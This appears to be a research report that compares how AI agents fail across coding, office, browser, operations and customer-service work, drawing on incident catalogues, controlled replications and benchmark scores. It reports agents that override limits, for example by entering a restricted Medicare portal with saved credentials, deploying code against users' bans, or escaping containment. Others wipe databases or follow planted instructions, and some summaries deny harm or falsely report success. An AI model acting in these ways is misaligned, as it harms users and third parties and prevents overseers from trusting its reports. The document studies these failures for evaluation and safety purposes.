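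Users can't rely on an agent's own summary to reveal harm. Cowork did notify Davidov about the deleted photos, but when Wang and colleagues rebuilt reported incidents, the final message from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

### Looking for failures inside companies

OpenAI's review shows that a company can find failures that nobody reported. OpenAI began the review after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and found the Medicare breach before anyone at Services Australia had noticed. But OpenAI was looking for misaligned behaviour, such as unauthorised access. If the agent had also got its figures on medical spending wrong, the review would probably have missed the error.

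In its reply about Kiro, Amazon also describes a process called Correction of Error, in which teams review operational failures together, whether or not customers were affected. These reviews could contain the evidence about operations agents that public catalogues lack. But outsiders learned about the Kiro incident through a leak, and Amazon then gave its own version in a few paragraphs.

Oso describes a similar incident at Meta, where a software engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a question on a company forum and the agent posted its answer there without permission. A colleague followed the advice, and for nearly two hours engineers without authorisation could access sensitive company and user data. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said that nobody had mishandled user data. If the bad advice had only led to a slow report, it might have passed as an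 ordinary mistake.

METR's pilot is one of the few outside studies of agents used within companies, but it collected only cases of deliberate misbehaviour, so it would leave out an accidental error in a spreadsheet.

Studies of ordinary use of Comet's agent and Cowork cover large numbers of real users, including many outside software, but they sort requests by subject and don't check the results. For example, 10% of requests to Comet's agent concerned shopping, but that figure doesn't show how many of the purchases were good. Even a full transcript might not be enough to judge a result, because a researcher would also need to see the other shops' prices, the missing expense sheet or the email that the agent archived.

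## Replications and benchmarks across kinds of agent

A researcher reading a real transcript may not be able to tell whether the agent missed a cheaper shop or left out an expense sheet. In a controlled test she can, because she set up the shops or the spreadsheets herself. She also sees every run, including failures that a real user would never have noticed or reported, so differences in reporting can't distort the results. But the choice of tasks still leans towards coding, for some of the same reasons that the public record does.

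### Rebuilding reported incidents

Wang and colleagues built 108 offline replications of 96 incidents from their ROGUE-AI catalogue. All but two have a matched control, a copy of the task that lacks only the hazard blamed in the incident report. In the Replit replication, a coding agent has to repair a broken search page during a code freeze. The project's tests recreate a database table whenever they run. In the incident version, that table is in the production database, so an agent that runs the tests to check its repair wipes 1,206 records. In the control, the table is in a temporary database, so running the tests does no harm.

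If $h$ is the harm and $H$ the hazard, the effect of the hazard on a model $M$ is

$$\tau_M = \Pr[h \mid \mathrm{do}(H)] - \Pr[h \mid \mathrm{do}(\neg H)],$$

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the condition instead of waiting for it to occur. After each run, a program inspects the files, payments or sent messages to decide whether harm occurred, and ignores what the agent says about it.

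Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek generally attempted each version three times. Depending on the model, they caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of control runs. In the Replit replication, they wiped the data in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 control runs. In the Medicare replication, they used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter the restricted part of the portal in 14 of the 15 runs with the hazard and in none of the 30 control runs.

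These averages combine 57 replications that produced harm at least once with 51 that never did. For 39 of the 51, the researchers later reproduced the reported harm by trying older or weaker models, allowing more turns or restoring details of the original product. That brings the total to 96 of 108, or 89%. This is the share of mistakes that at least one model made under some faithful version of the conditions, and it is weak evidence of how current models usually behave. The $441,000 wallet transfer, for example, was reproduced only with Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model.

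Newer models may also do better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of runs on the 63 replications it could attempt, compared with 15% to 35% for the five models on the same 63.

### Harm by cause and setting

Wang and colleagues report harm rates by cause but not by kind of agent. The causes are a rough guide to how kinds of agent differ, because coding accounts for a much larger share of incidents with some causes than with others. For each cause, the table shows coding's share of the catalogued incidents and the range of harm rates across the five models.

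| Cause | Coding's share of incidents | Replications | Harm when the hazard was present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | 21 of 25 | 10 | 17–21% |
| Breaking an explicit rule | 6 of 8 | 8 | 0–30% |
| Following planted instructions | 27 of 82 | 43 | 0–28% |
| Unchecked authority (a drastic step without confirmation or a limit) | 6 of 27 | 19 | 29–44% |
| Malicious or altered tool | 4 of 21 | 13 | 49–73% |
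| Goal overreach | 1 of 27 | 9 | 21–45% |
| Fabrication | 0 of 6 | 4 | 0–20% |

Agents did harm less often in replications of wrong targets and broken rules, the causes most typical of coding, than in replications of unchecked authority or a malicious tool. So the results don't suggest that coding dominates the record because its hazards are unusually hard to avoid. The comparison is rough because the replications of a cause don't contain the same mix of settings as the catalogue. The fabrication figures, which are most relevant to customer service, come from only four replications.

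Seven of the nine replications with several agents working together passed the researchers' statistical test for an effect of the hazard, as did seven of the 15 involving the tool supply chain. By contrast, 11 of the 12 prompt injections, mostly against enterprise and assistant products, produced no harm with the five models. One of these is the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Most of the public record on enterprise agents comes from staged attacks, so part of it may describe weaknesses that current models no longer have. But when the researchers reran eight of the exploits with missing product details restored, individual models fell for up to four.

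Outcomes also vary widely within one kind of agent. The researchers ran 15 replications at least 30 times each with one model, GPT-5.6-luna. In two replications involving office agents, the model repeated the deletion of Summer Yue's inbox in none of 30 runs, but destroyed documents that iCloud had reduced to placeholders in 28 of 30. It entered the restricted statistics portal in 21 of 30 runs, but never repeated the wallet transfer or the Replit deletion in 60 runs of each. Across the main tests, differences between replications explain 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models explain only 2%. Knowing that an agent sorts email would therefore help little in predicting harm without knowing what is in the mailbox.

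The simulations seem reasonably close to real products, at least for destructive actions. In ten replications of such actions, Codex and Claude Code each did harm in 3 of 30 runs, while the same models in the researchers' own software did harm in 3 and 4. Every harmful run in the two products came from the iCloud case. The study did not include a comparable check on a shipped customer-service agent.

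### From a working cause to a failure rate

Every task in the replications contains the hazard, which may be rare in ordinary use. If $q$ is the share of ordinary tasks that contain the hazard and $h$ is the share of those in which the agent does harm, the agent causes $q \times h$ harmful failures per task. A replication estimates $h$ but not $q$.

Suppose a coding hazard turns up in one of every 10,000 tasks and agents that meet it do harm 25% of the time, causing 25 harmful failures per million tasks. If customer-service agents meet a different hazard in one of every 100 tasks and do harm 5% of the time, they cause 500 per million. A replication study would make the coding agent look five times as dangerous, although it does harm a twentieth as often. These numbers are made up, but $q$ matters a lot in real coding work too. Any plausible failure rate there is far below 18–33%, because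 few people would keep using an agent that did serious damage in a quarter of its sessions.

An incident can be replicated only if someone has reported it, so all the filters on the public record also affect replications. Wang and colleagues reduced this effect by sorting incidents into 38 classes, each defined by a setting and a cause, and replicating at least one incident from every class. Their simulation of destructive actions by a coding agent contains 19 of the 108 replications, or 18%, although coding incidents make up 34% of the catalogue. The other simulations probably include some coding incidents too. Customer support has about five replications, judging by the counts for the other nine simulations.

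A class exists only if the catalogue contains at least one example of it. Coding agents have seven classes and customer-facing agents have three. If an agent gives a shopper the wrong refund deadline and the shopper believes it, that kind of failure can't become a fourth class until someone discovers the error. Within each class, the researchers preferred incidents with the strongest evidence, ranking a company's own post-mortem highest and cases known only from the news lowest. That makes sense if the aim is to reconstruct incidents faithfully, but it favours well-documented failures again.

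Even good reports leave out details needed to replicate an incident. Of the 51 replications that were harmless at first, 11 needed a product detail missing from the report, such as whether the interface displayed images in the agent's reply. Of the 12 that never reproduced the incident, seven involve destructive actions or cloud operations. Their reports give the harmful command but little of the conversation before it, so the researchers had to guess what led the agent to run it. Such guesses can change whether the incident repeats. When another AI model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions, the two versions gave the same result for only six.

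### What benchmark builders choose to test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. Benchmark builders can choose any kind of work, whether or not anyone has reported an agent failing at it, and they have mostly chosen programming. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* examines 43 benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. The researchers had a language model match a sample of 10,288 tasks to fields in O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, and found about 90% agreement when two people checked 90 of them.

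The tasks are heavily concentrated in computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the examples and legal work for 0.3%, although the study estimates that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work could be done on a computer. Many tasks require getting information or working with computers, but few involve interacting with other people, which is most of what a customer-service agent does.

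These percentages describe the sample, which includes every task from the small benchmarks but only about 300 from most of the large ones. The eight software-engineering benchmarks make up about 25% of the sample but 34% of all 72,342 tasks. One benchmark, ColBench, accounts for most of the difference. Tasks from other benchmarks can also count as computer work, so coding's exact share depends on the method. But the shortage of management and legal tasks is too large for sampling to explain easily.

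The researchers attribute the imbalance mainly to convenience. Benchmark builders favour fields where they can state a task clearly and check the result automatically. Coding allows both, and researchers can score agents with the same test suites that developers use to find broken programs. The study acknowledges that some of the concentration may be justified, because programs can do many other kinds of work. But the concentration leaves researchers with much less evidence about the agents whose failures are also missing from the public record.

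Testing customer service agents takes more preparation. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 tasks across five invented businesses. The hotel and travel bookings alone required a 3,684-word policy, 17 database tables, 38 tools and a simulated customer who reveals some facts only if the agent asks. A program then checks that the agent changed the right records and no others.

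What this benchmark measures also depends on what is easy to check. Only 30 of the 507 tasks assess the agent's final message to the user. In the other 477, an agent could misstate a policy and still pass if it left the records as required. Thinkingbox is therefore good at detecting a refund to the wrong person, but poor at detecting false statements like the one Jake Moffatt took to a tribunal.

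Safety benchmarks can also leave out failures that involve no attacker. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests of planted instructions. Every InjecAgent case involves an attacker, and together the cases cover three of the registry's twelve attack surfaces. The registry has 92 failures without an attacker, 87 of which did real harm. Someone choosing between models could therefore be misled by results from attacks alone. In the ROGUE-AI replications, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 runs with planted instructions but did harm in 26% of runs without an attacker.

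### The same models at different work

The tables OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 contain no customer-service test, but Thinkingbox includes some of the same models. The next table lists scores from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* alongside those of Li and colleagues. All scores are percentages, and higher is better.

| Work and test | Source | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
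|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, DeepSWE | OpenAI | 74.1 | 72.7 | 73.7 |
| Coding, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | OpenAI | 57.9 | 37.3 | 52.6 |
| Operating a computer, OSWorld 2.0 | OpenAI | 72.6 | 65.7 | 70.2 |
| Professional work, AutomationBench | OpenAI | 41.4 | 18.1 | 26.9 |
| Retail customers, Thinkingbox | Li and colleagues | 71.7 | 67.7 | 80.7 |
| Travel bookings, Thinkingbox | Li and colleagues | 55.9 | 60.3 | 50.0 |
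| Car insurance, Thinkingbox | Li and colleagues | 46.6 | 65.3 | 65.8 |
| A bank's internal IT support, Thinkingbox | Li and colleagues | 60.9 | 59.1 | 70.6 |
| A consultancy's IT and HR support, Thinkingbox | Li and colleagues | 56.8 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

Benchmark scores don't cleanly separate coding from other kinds of agent work. GPT-6 Astra's two coding scores differ by 16 points, and its scores with retail and insurance customers differ by 25. A good coding score also doesn't reliably predict performance in support work. GPT-6 Astra leads both coding tests, but its average on Thinkingbox is 58.3%, about eight points below Claude Opus 5's.

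The numbers are not directly comparable. OpenAI reports the best result across thinking-time settings, and its OSWorld score gives partial credit, while Thinkingbox credits only fully correct outcomes and averages 20 attempts. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) have since announced newer models, so current scores will already be different.

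Differences in difficulty between benchmarks are the bigger obstacle. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark built from professional projects, Codex with GPT-5.5 fully passed 23.3% of the tasks that can be done on a Linux computer. The same combination scores 82% on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench. Both tests use a command line, yet the 59-point difference between them is larger than any difference between kinds of work in the table. Similarly, GPT-5.4 scored 65.4% on Thinkingbox but only 25.7% on the business email and office tasks in *EmailBench* (2026). Email may be harder than customer service, or *EmailBench* may have harder tasks. Some of the failures on *EmailBench* also reflect tools that the agent couldn't use.

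Comparing fields within one benchmark removes some of these problems, but the results conflict. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer-management software, customer support is the hardest field. Sixteen models average 56% on support and 77% on travel, the next hardest, and every model does worse on support than overall. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) finds customer service comparatively easy and calendar work hardest, with no model scoring above 62 out of 100 on calendars. "Customer service" evidently covers tasks of very different difficulty.

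Scoring rules can themselves create a gap between kinds of work. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) compares 30 agents on multilingual office work and finds that commerce is a common weakness. At least 24 of the agents failed the same five commerce tasks. The legal tasks give partial credit, so a local mistake loses a few points, while a similar mistake in a commerce task can reduce the score to zero. The best agent passed 95% of the legal tasks, whereas two leading models averaged only about 50–55% on legal work in *Agents' Last Exam*.

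Training may also favour coding. The two models in *Agents' Last Exam* did best in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, and worst in education, where they scored below 25%. The researchers suspect this is partly because training gives models far more practice with the tools used in work close to coding than with those used in specialised professions. If so, agents may fail more often in the fields where fewer failures become public. The high score in agriculture is a reason to be cautious about this explanation, because other fields are closer to programming.

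### Different ways to fail

A failed benchmark task usually means unfinished work, whereas most catalogued incidents involve damage. A small gain in completed tasks can accompany a large drop in harm. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the OSWorld score rose from 65.7% to 72.6%, while the rate of bad outcomes on OpenAI's own test of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour fell from 22.0% to 2.4%.

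The kinds of failure also depend on the task. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) gave browser tasks to five coding-agent setups, including Claude Code and Codex. They failed 633 of 1,500 runs, or 42%, but earned partial credit in 59% of the failures. Typically, the agent prepared a record without saving it, created a file on its own computer without adding it to the website, or answered in text instead of updating a page. These mistakes make sense for an agent that usually works with local files. In the recorded coding sessions, by contrast, developers complained most often about ignored instructions.

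In Thinkingbox, about 80% of failures on average came from trouble with tools. The agent didn't recover from an error or an unsuccessful search, and sometimes carried on as though the step had worked. Another 10% were wrong updates, in which the agent's change went through but left the records in the wrong state. For example, it might cancel the wrong order and report that everything was done.

Wrong updates are the closest match in this benchmark to a silent failure, and they have become much rarer in the best models. OpenAI's older o3-pro failed 81% of attempts, and 28% of those failures were wrong updates, which is roughly 22% of all attempts. GPT-6 Astra failed 41.7% of attempts, and 1.9% of those failures were wrong updates. That is about 0.8% of all attempts, or about 8,000 wrong updates in a million such requests. Neither percentage is a rate of silent failure, because some agents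 that made a wrong update may have admitted a problem, and some that had tool trouble may have claimed success.

Running the same task repeatedly shows whether an agent's failures are random. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, it would succeed 20 times out of 20 on only about 0.03% of tasks ($0.665^{20}$). It did so on 47.5%. The agent handles some requests reliably and fails repeatedly at others, so a customer who retries a failed request may well see it fail again. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B is less predictable. It solved 89% of tasks at least once in 20 tries but only 11% every time, so a company that tests each task once could easily approve an agent that later fails the same task.

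### What a person could have noticed

Neither Thinkingbox nor the ROGUE-AI replications had a human user interact with the agent, so they can't show whether experts catch more mistakes than novices. Their records do show the mistakes the agents made.

An agent's closing message would often have misled someone who read nothing else. GPT-5.6-luna omitted or denied the harm in 18 of its 49 harmful sessions, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in a larger share of its own. Reading the whole transcript would help only some of the time. Wang and colleagues had an AI model examine 164 harmful sessions from two of the tested models. In 64 of them, something the agent had read before the damage revealed the hazard, such as a list of zero-byte files. A person watching could have seen the same list, but probably only someone who knew how iCloud stores files would have stopped the agent. In the other 100, even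 an expert who read every line would have found no such evidence before the damage.

None of the agents named the hazard before acting in any of the 164 sessions, and in 15 they quoted the evidence without treating it as a risk. Adding a plain warning to each tool's output, such as a note that the tests erase the production database, cut harm by Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 1 run in 40. When the note gave the fact without the consequence, the rate was 58%. This suggests that showing a customer or an office worker the raw facts may not be enough, though people may respond to warnings differently.

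The five models did no harm under two other safeguards, in 135 runs that required approval before risky actions and 141 runs with software that tracked where data came from. However, a simulated user gave the approvals and allowed only what the task required, so it never approved a harmful step out of haste or confusion. A developer may recognise a command that deletes a database, but the manager who asked an agent to add up the department's expenses would see a request to save the report, with a plausible total and no sign that a sheet was missing.

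## Extending conclusions about coding agents to other agents

Most of the available evidence on agent failures concerns agents that write software, but some of it applies to a company that wants an agent to answer customers or pay invoices. A failure mechanism, such as acting on the wrong account, can carry over to a field where nobody has reported it yet. Failure rates and typical kinds of harm carry over much less well.

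### Why the lessons might carry over

Different kinds of agent often run on the same models, so a weakness in a model or in how it handles long sessions could appear in any kind of work. Claude, for example, powers both Claude Code and Cowork. Summer Yue blamed context compaction for her office agent's deletions. *Scheming in the wild* describes a coding agent that lost data during compaction after twice telling its user that the data was safely on disk.

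Office agents also do some of their work by writing code. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave four models tools for editing documents. GPT 5.4 ran code for 45% of its edits, compared with 10% for the older GPT 4.1. Cowork deleted Nick Davidov's family photos with a terminal command, so lessons from coding agents about dangerous commands apply directly to it.

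If other industries give agents freedom similar to what coding agents have, they may see similar failures a year or two later. Anthropic found that software engineers were the first to use agents at scale and that other industries were only beginning to experiment. In its study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic looks to coding for "early signals" about knowledge work in general, though it says it doesn't have full answers yet.

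The best argument for extending these conclusions to other agents is that many of the mechanisms behind the failures have nothing to do with code. Wang and colleagues took 208 harmful sessions from their replications and found the first harmful step in each. They changed one thing, such as adding a warning or removing the request for that step, and reran the same model at that step. This identified at least one cause in 118 sessions. In 94 of those, the task instructions called for the harmful step or the agent had never seen the hazard.

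Both conditions can easily arise in an accounts department. Suppose a clerk pays an invoice by hand, and an agent told to clear the list of unpaid invoices then pays it again. Paying the invoice was part of the agent's task, and nothing the agent read showed that the clerk had already paid it.

### Why they might not

In the replications, differences between the incidents' tasks and environments explained most of the variation in harm, while differences between the five models explained almost none. A shared model is therefore weak evidence that a conclusion about an agent working in a code repository also applies to one working in a mailbox.

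Known incidents outside coding also have different causes. The table uses Wang and colleagues' counts of incidents without outside influence, and leaves out vendor evaluations, the tool supply chain and groups of agents.

| Cause | Coding | Office | Browser | Operations | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | 21 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unchecked authority | 6 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
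| Breaking an explicit rule | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal overreach | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fabrication | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A recovery attempt that made things worse | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 36 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

In 21 of the 36 incidents involving coding agents, the agent acted on the wrong target. Among the other four kinds of agent, only 2 of 22 incidents had that cause, and in 14 the agent took a drastic step with unchecked authority. Wrong targets may be more common outside coding than these counts suggest, because some mistakes never reach a catalogue. Someone who receives an email meant for another person, for example, may delete it without reporting it. Even so, a company that planned its safeguards around coding incidents alone would give too little attention to drastic steps taken with unchecked authority, which already occur with other agents.

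Conclusions about one kind of coding agent don't fully apply even to another kind. Tang and colleagues found that ignored constraints made up 49% of failures in command-line sessions and 32% in sessions inside a code editor, while faulty code made up 8% of failures in command-line sessions and 23% in editor sessions. The two groups also used different products for different tasks, so the interface may not be the cause. Still, the mix of failures differs so much between these two settings that there is little reason to expect the same mix from help-desk agents.

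Models are also unusually good at handling code. Laban and colleagues assembled 310 sets of documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. They asked each model to make a change and then reverse it, ten times with various changes. A perfect model would end up with the original document. In one task, the model had to split a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them again in date order.

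Python was the only field in which most models kept at least 98% of the content, and 17 of 19 did so. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields, and three leading models lost about 25% of the content on average. Some of that damage came from the reversing steps, which few real users would ask for. Newer models will probably do better, since scores rose from 14.7% for GPT 4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4, released 16 months later. But both points apply to Python as well, so they don't explain its lead. The paper advises users not to generalise a model's abilities from one field to another.

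Other fields often lack the tests and version control that developers have. For example, if a support agent gives a customer a wrong answer and the customer changes their plans because of it, a support manager can't reverse that change.

Coding agents and other agents also tend to harm different people. Jason Lemkin chose Replit's coding agent, watched it work and could stop using it, whereas Jake Moffatt was a customer who didn't choose Air Canada's chatbot and had no control over its settings. When a customer is the one harmed by a mistake, the company has less reason to look for it. Coding agents also harm outsiders, though, such as the students who used DataTalks.Club.

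### What published studies claim about other agents

*Scheming in the wild* makes the boldest extension. It found numerous attempts by coding assistants to put code into live systems after their users had forbidden it, and suggests that specialist coding models may have acquired an implicit goal to write code. It argues that "any domain specific model" could likewise acquire a goal to complete its own kind of task despite restrictions. For example, a support agent with such a goal might keep answering a customer who has asked to speak to a person.

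There isn't much evidence for this. The paper reports finding no explicit case of a model guarding a goal, and an agent that had forgotten or misread the ban would have behaved the same way. Many coding assistants also run on general-purpose models, so their persistence may not come from specialist training. If it doesn't, a support agent without that training could show it too. Researchers could help settle this by giving one model the same prohibition in a coding task and in a refund task.

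Yan is more cautious. Many of the developers in the 30 episodes couldn't tell which of their rules the software enforced. Yan expects the same problems to be harder for people who use workplace and consumer agents, but calls this "a hypothesis". The hypothesis is reasonable, but it could be wrong for simple products, because a shopping agent with a single spending limit has fewer rules to misunderstand than a coding agent with rule files in several folders.

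Wang and colleagues advise people who build agents of any kind to keep the credentials for live systems in an account that the agent can't use, and to require a person's approval for destructive commands and payments. These measures would have helped Lemkin, and the payment rule might have stopped Nik Pash's agent from giving away its whole holding. Neither measure would have helped Moffatt, because a chatbot needs no special permission to misstate a policy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their catalogue "likely over-represents incidents that people write about".

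Anthropic warns that many of its strongest findings about how people supervise agents come from Claude Code and "may not generalize to other domains or products". For instance, experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than beginners do. A bank's customers can't supervise its support agent this way, even with experience, because they don't see what the agent is doing.

### Are failures mainly sudden data loss?

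Most of the best-known cases involve deletions, but fewer than half of the 72 real harms that Wang and colleagues catalogued involved data loss. Ten were data leaks, and in ten an agent escaped the environment meant to contain it. In the recorded coding sessions, about nine in ten failures did no more than waste the developer's effort and weaken their trust.

Office agents provide the most support for this belief outside coding, since the known cases include deleted emails and photos. The document tests suggest that deletion may become less typical. Laban and colleagues found that weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas leading models mostly left it in place but corrupted it.

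About 80% of the damage still came suddenly, from occasional large errors in which a single change and its reversal caused a loss of at least ten percentage points. An office agent could therefore ruin a ledger in one step while leaving every row in place, so the owner would see a complete file with some wrong amounts.

The evidence suggests that customer-service agents fail mainly by making false statements and leaving customers unable to reach a person, rather than by losing data. The best-documented cases involving browser agents are an unwanted purchase and an intrusion into a government portal. Operations agents have deleted a cloud environment and sent money to a stranger. There are too few cases involving browser or operations agents to show which failure is most common for either.

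### Do users notice?

A record built from users' reports would give this impression even if people missed most failures. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people miss failures by having 36 participants complete Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed a set of checks, and sometimes contained a defect the checks didn't catch.

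Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it. The researchers had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI, and several said it took an obvious error for them to realise they had stopped checking. One said that an invented article in a list of sources "snapped me out of it".

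People miss defects even in code they can run, so they probably miss many in work they can't test. This is an inference from coding, and it has exceptions. For example, a lawyer may spot a wrong clause at a glance because she knows what the contract should contain.

Studies of browser agents provide some direct evidence. In *ReUseIt* (2025), participants inspected web tasks that an agent had failed to complete. They found a missing filter or an unfinished action relatively easily, but other errors were more ambiguous. Their job was to find out what had gone wrong, whereas an ordinary shopper may not know that anything had. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) describes someone who discovered at checkout that the agent had put four items in the cart instead of one. The checkout page worked as a test for that error, but it wouldn't show that another shop was cheaper.

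Better design can help users find an agent's errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a redesigned display of an agent's actions on 12 people, who found errors faster with it. The errors users notice today may therefore be a poor guide to the ones they will notice in later products.

There is less evidence for the other three kinds. The document tests involved no human readers, so they can't show how many office workers would notice a corrupted file. The customer surveys measure satisfaction and complaints, not whether people recognised wrong answers. For agents that work unattended, OpenAI's Medicare case is evidence against the belief, because the company found the intrusion only in a later review.

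### Can the damage be undone?

*Scheming in the wild* says the harm it recorded was mostly recoverable because the agents worked with code and data. It warns that this pattern is not "a stable baseline" and argues that the same behaviour would do more damage if companies gave agents control of more money or critical infrastructure.

The recorded coding sessions allow a rough test of that explanation, because some of the damage in them reached systems outside the project. According to the percentages that Tang and colleagues report, about 1,040 episodes damaged code or the task in hand, and only one of those was hard to reverse. About 49 damaged an outside system, and five of those were hard to reverse. The difference is roughly a hundredfold:

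$$\frac{5/49}{1/1{,}040} \approx 106.$$

The exact figure is unreliable because it depends on six episodes and the severity labels were often wrong, but its direction supports the paper's explanation. Browser, operations and customer-service agents spend much of their time acting on outside systems or on other people's affairs, so their mistakes could be harder to undo even if they were no more frequent.

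Recovery can be difficult in coding too. Yan found that the user's intervention fully contained the problem in only six of the 30 episodes. Of the 19 reports that described the repair work, only one described a small repair. When one Gemini CLI user typed "STOP", the agent stopped editing and then ran a command to reverse its changes without checking for unsaved work. Easy recoveries are probably more common than these hand-picked episodes suggest.

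Anthropic's figure is the most reassuring: only 0.8% of tool calls appeared to be irreversible. About half of the calls were for software engineering. If none of those were irreversible, the share among the other half would be about 1.6%, which is the highest it could be. If agents outside coding averaged ten calls per session, up to 16% of their sessions could contain an irreversible action.

Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which is ordinary work for a support agent. Most irreversible actions do no harm. When an agent makes a mistake, the company can send a correction or pay compensation, as Air Canada eventually had to, but only if someone discovers the mistake.

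The evidence on whether office agents' mistakes can be undone is mixed. Apple helped Davidov recover his photos, but in the iCloud placeholder case, the agent had deleted the originals and kept empty copies. For operations agents, a few famous cases can't show how many ordinary payments or orders companies reverse.

### Do few reports mean few failures?

An absence of reports is some evidence of safety, but often very little. In the invented example with five reporting stages, a million customer-service tasks with a 4% failure rate produced an average of 0.48 records. At a failure rate of 1%, the average would be 0.12. A reader who finds no records can compare how likely that is at each rate:

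$$\frac{e^{-0.12}}{e^{-0.48}} \approx 1.4.$$

An empty catalogue is only 1.4 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one, so someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 59%. With the reporting probability assumed for coding, the two rates would produce about 22 and 86 records, so it would be easy to tell them apart by the number of records.

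Even well-reported fields look different when someone searches a new source. *Scheming in the wild* found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents it had collected from X. This finding matters more for coding agents than for other agents because X has so many technical users.

Audits by clients of Fin and Zendesk weaken, to different degrees, the belief that customer-service agents are safe when no failures are publicly reported. Both clients found unresolved cases without needing a public report. Benchmarks show that browser and office agents fail many difficult tasks, but not how often such tasks come up in ordinary use. Most of the evidence on routine operations is in internal reviews and accounts that outsiders can't check.

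### The opposite error

The small number of reports from other fields is also not evidence that agents there fail often, because few reports are slightly more likely if agents fail rarely. Showing that they do fail often would take other evidence, such as poor test results or missing safeguards, and the findings on both are mixed.

Poor test results may not carry over to finished products. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes the document tests as a stress test with little human checking between steps. It says that products can reduce the damage with repeated verification and tools made for a particular field, and that the tests didn't measure whether users got what they needed. Microsoft sells such products and benefits from this interpretation, but the paper that reported the tests also says that its simple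 set of tools was not a state-of-the-art agent.

Safeguards appear to be common. Anthropic found signs of at least one, such as restricted permissions or human approval, behind 80% of tool calls. If every coding call had a safeguard, about 60% of the others must have had one too:

$$\frac{0.8 - 0.5}{0.5} = 0.6.$$

By the same reasoning, a person was involved in some way in at least 46% of the calls outside coding, because the overall figure was 73%. Claude inferred these safeguards from what it could see of each call, so the figures are estimates. Safeguards can also fail. One Gemini CLI user had 14 rules against dangerous commands, and the tool listed them all as active, but the agent still deleted a project branch twice.

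Many agents outside coding also have less power to do harm. A support bot with read-only access to orders can mislead a customer, but it can't cancel an order. People may also be more careful with important work. In the interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one participant said they didn't use AI output directly for high-priority tasks but accepted it more readily when little was at stake. This is less reassuring than limited access, since other participants admitted checking less when they were in a hurry.

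A direct check would be better evidence than any of these arguments, and it could be small, because estimating a failure rate takes far fewer transcripts than estimating the reporting probability. If a company checked 300 randomly chosen support conversations against its policies and records and found no wrong answers, the true rate would probably be below 1%, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. Ten wrong answers would suggest a rate between about 1.8% and 6%. To find out whether its support agent was worse than a coding agent, the company would also need an equally careful check of a random sample of coding sessions, including those in which nobody complained.
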